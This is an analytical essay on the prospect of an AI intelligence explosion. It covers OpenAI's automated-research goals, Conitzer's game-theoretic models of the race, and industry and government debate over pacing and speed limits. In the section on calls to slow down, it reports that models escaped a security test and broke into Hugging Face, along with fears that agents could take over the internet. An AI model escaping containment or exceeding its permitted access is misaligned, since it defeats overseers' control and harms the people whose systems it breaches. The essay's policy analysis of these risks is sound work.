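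### Who says they are trying

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he called these goals the core of the company's research programme. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

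Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now do 3.1 agent-workdays of work for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June they were still doing less than people. But researchers rarely assigned high-level planning to the agents.

A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI (2026) estimates how often the agents succeed without help. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. It ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. At 35% per task, an agent would complete five tasks in a row about once in 190 attempts. This figure understates what agents can do, because they can check their work and try again, but it may help explain why people remain central to the process.

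OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and that its reports don't signal an intention to pursue it. Yet the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would meet a large part of the main starting condition. OpenAI could therefore put in place most of what an explosion needs while sincerely saying it has no plan to cause one.

Some newer companies are more direct. Recursive describes itself on its website as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence", and Conitzer also lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks making AI research fully autonomous is probably the worst idea in human history. He also thinks the companies are getting close to it.

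A stated aim is good evidence that someone will try, but weak evidence that they know how. Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction while he still suspected the wrong element. OpenAI does have a definite method for speeding up research, which is to give agents longer tasks and use the results to train better agents. Meeting its first deadline makes its second more believable, although OpenAI set and defined the goal itself and judged its own success. To show that this method could produce an intelligence explosion, OpenAI would also need evidence that each round of improvement helps the next one enough. Neither OpenAI nor any of the new companies has published such evidence.

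### Conditions for going ahead

At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, the organisers asked Conitzer's working group to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical but spent two sessions filling in a spreadsheet.

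They ended up with many conditions, ranging from fairly concrete ones, such as making computer systems harder to hack, to much more demanding ones, such as a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Someone wanted assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

Part of the trouble was that the participants meant different things by recursive self-improvement. AI already seems to speed up processes in which people still do some of the steps. A process in which people only approve the AI's proposals would be different, but they might find those proposals hard to judge and approve them anyway.

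Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that they imagined different outcomes. If the process takes off, it might produce a much stronger version of present AI that still works mainly through computers. It might instead produce AI that runs factories and builds things in the physical world, but reasons in ways people can follow. Or the AI might understand the world in terms people can't grasp, so that asking for their views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better cybersecurity would be sensible preparation for the first outcome but nearly useless for the last. Conitzer's own condition is that people first learn to think clearly about which outcome to expect.

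He also doubts the popular shortcut of having AI do the research on keeping AI safe. If people handed over all of that research, building the AI that does it would be their last piece of safety work, and they would have to get it right without knowing what they were preparing for.

### When the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Some people at the event described the race to self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. Others at the event disagreed. Conitzer, who works on game theory, wrote down a simple game to find out whether the description was right.

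Two players, such as companies or countries, each choose whether to start. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1, but every process that starts does expected damage of r to each player. If both start and the damage adds up, each player's payoff is 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

The table shows one player's payoffs for the values Conitzer uses. In its last row, a second process adds no damage to the first.

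| r | Does the damage add up? | Both start | Only you start | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither has a reason to start |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

If the damage from each player's start is added together, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does. A selfish player therefore starts whenever r is below 1. If r is above 1/2, both players are worse off when both start than when neither does. So the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

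Conitzer says most people at the event would put r well above 3/2. If they are right and the damage adds up, a company that starts hurts itself, so it can't justify starting by pointing to competition.

The last row covers a different kind of danger, in which either every self-improvement process ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. A second process therefore adds no danger. If the other player holds back, you do better to hold back too, because you would lose 1/2 by starting. But if the other player has already started, you lose 1/2 by joining in and 3/2 by holding back. Both players holding back can therefore persist once they expect it, and so can both starting. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky if the other might not.

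Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would be foolish to light candles alone. But if one lights them anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since the house will burn down regardless if it is flammable. He finds it strange that both would end up lighting candles, when lighting none seems the obvious default. His best explanation is that the neighbours were used to tiny, harmless candles and kept going out of habit when only large ones were on sale, much as AI companies are used to pushing ahead with weaker systems.

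He expects the actual damage to fall between these two assumptions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2. When r is above 2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does.

Both players in the game have the same r, but real companies disagree about the danger. Suppose an optimist believes r is 1/4, a pessimist believes it is 3/2, and a second process adds no damage. The optimist starts whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist then expects to lose 1/2 by joining and 3/2 by holding back, so the pessimist starts too.

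Conitzer calls the button "mostly a convenient abstraction" and says there may be no such sharp decision in reality, though people could create one by clearly defining a red line. A clear line matters especially in the Stag Hunt, where each player holds back only if confident that the other is doing the same. If the start is gradual, a company can't easily tell whether its rival has started, and may not know whether it has started itself.

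### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. Anthropic had asked for a similar option in June. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

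Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

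Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"* describes international agreements he considered, from banning clearly dangerous uses to limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought a broad pause was unlikely soon, because countries would find it hard to check compliance and some might cheat.

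Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis said they agreed that a slower pace was needed. Altman promised the same access for evaluators and said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop runs on the models companies use internally.

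Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed coordination. According to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026), he argued that competition and legal liability already give every company reason to train its models safely. Liability could in principle solve a Prisoner's Dilemma by making each company pay for the damage it does to others. But no company can pay for damage larger than everything it owns, and Amodei fears damage on that scale.

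David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, asked why the companies needed the government. He wrote that they could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to, Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Senator John Cornyn gave one answer, that developers are free to slow down but their rivals and America's adversaries will not, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada "yavaşlama" çağrıları ABD'de tartışmaya neden oldu*.

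Other critics asked who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead may well benefit from rules that hold everyone at their current speed. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it has no bearing on whether the loop is getting stronger.

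Governments were unenthusiastic about the proposal at first. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. By the end of September, however, the White House and AI companies had reached an accord backing steps similar to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators.

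In an assessment published on 28 September, Hinton and his co-authors warned that a year's worth of advances could happen in weeks, and that once an explosion begins "the window for action may close". They also said an explosion was far from certain, since a shortage of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. They asked governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to prepare ways of pausing it. These measures make sense even if an explosion is unlikely, because governments could not set them up in a few weeks.

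### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

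If training a model takes three months, a 14-day wait makes each round about 15% longer and a 90-day wait roughly doubles it. The wait would matter much more if training became very fast. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. If every round doubled capability, 26 rounds would multiply it 67 million times, and four to six rounds would multiply it 16 to 64 times.

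By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum wait between models rules out a mathematical singularity. But the wait doesn't reduce how much each model contributes to the next, so a loop above the threshold would stay above it but run more slowly. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile, which gave him time to put the rod back.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such commitments are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by leading the field makes its rivals race too. He also says companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know in time.

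### Feasible for whom?

None of these choices affects whether an intelligence explosion is possible. A law can't change how much a better model speeds up research, any more than a ban on uranium would have changed how many neutrons each fission releases.

A company's own choice to hold back doesn't make an explosion less feasible for that company, but other people's choices can. Anthropic's 14-day wait, like Chalmers's defeater of disinclination, leaves an explosion as feasible for Anthropic as before, because the company could drop the wait at any time. But if a company would have a 30% chance of success without interference, and there is a 50% chance that regulators enforcing a law would stop it first, its chance falls to 15%.

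Restraint can also be feasible for one actor but not for another, which explains much of the disagreement between Sacks and Amodei. Anthropic could refuse to build superintelligence, as Sacks says, but as Amodei points out, it can't make everyone else refuse. A general pause is feasible only if the companies and governments involved can check on one another, and in November 2026 they were only beginning to develop ways to do this.

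If an intelligence explosion can start gradually, even a company that sincerely refuses to start one could still do so by adopting better research tools every month without measuring the strength of the feedback loop. A waiting period partly avoids this problem because it applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to know where the threshold is.
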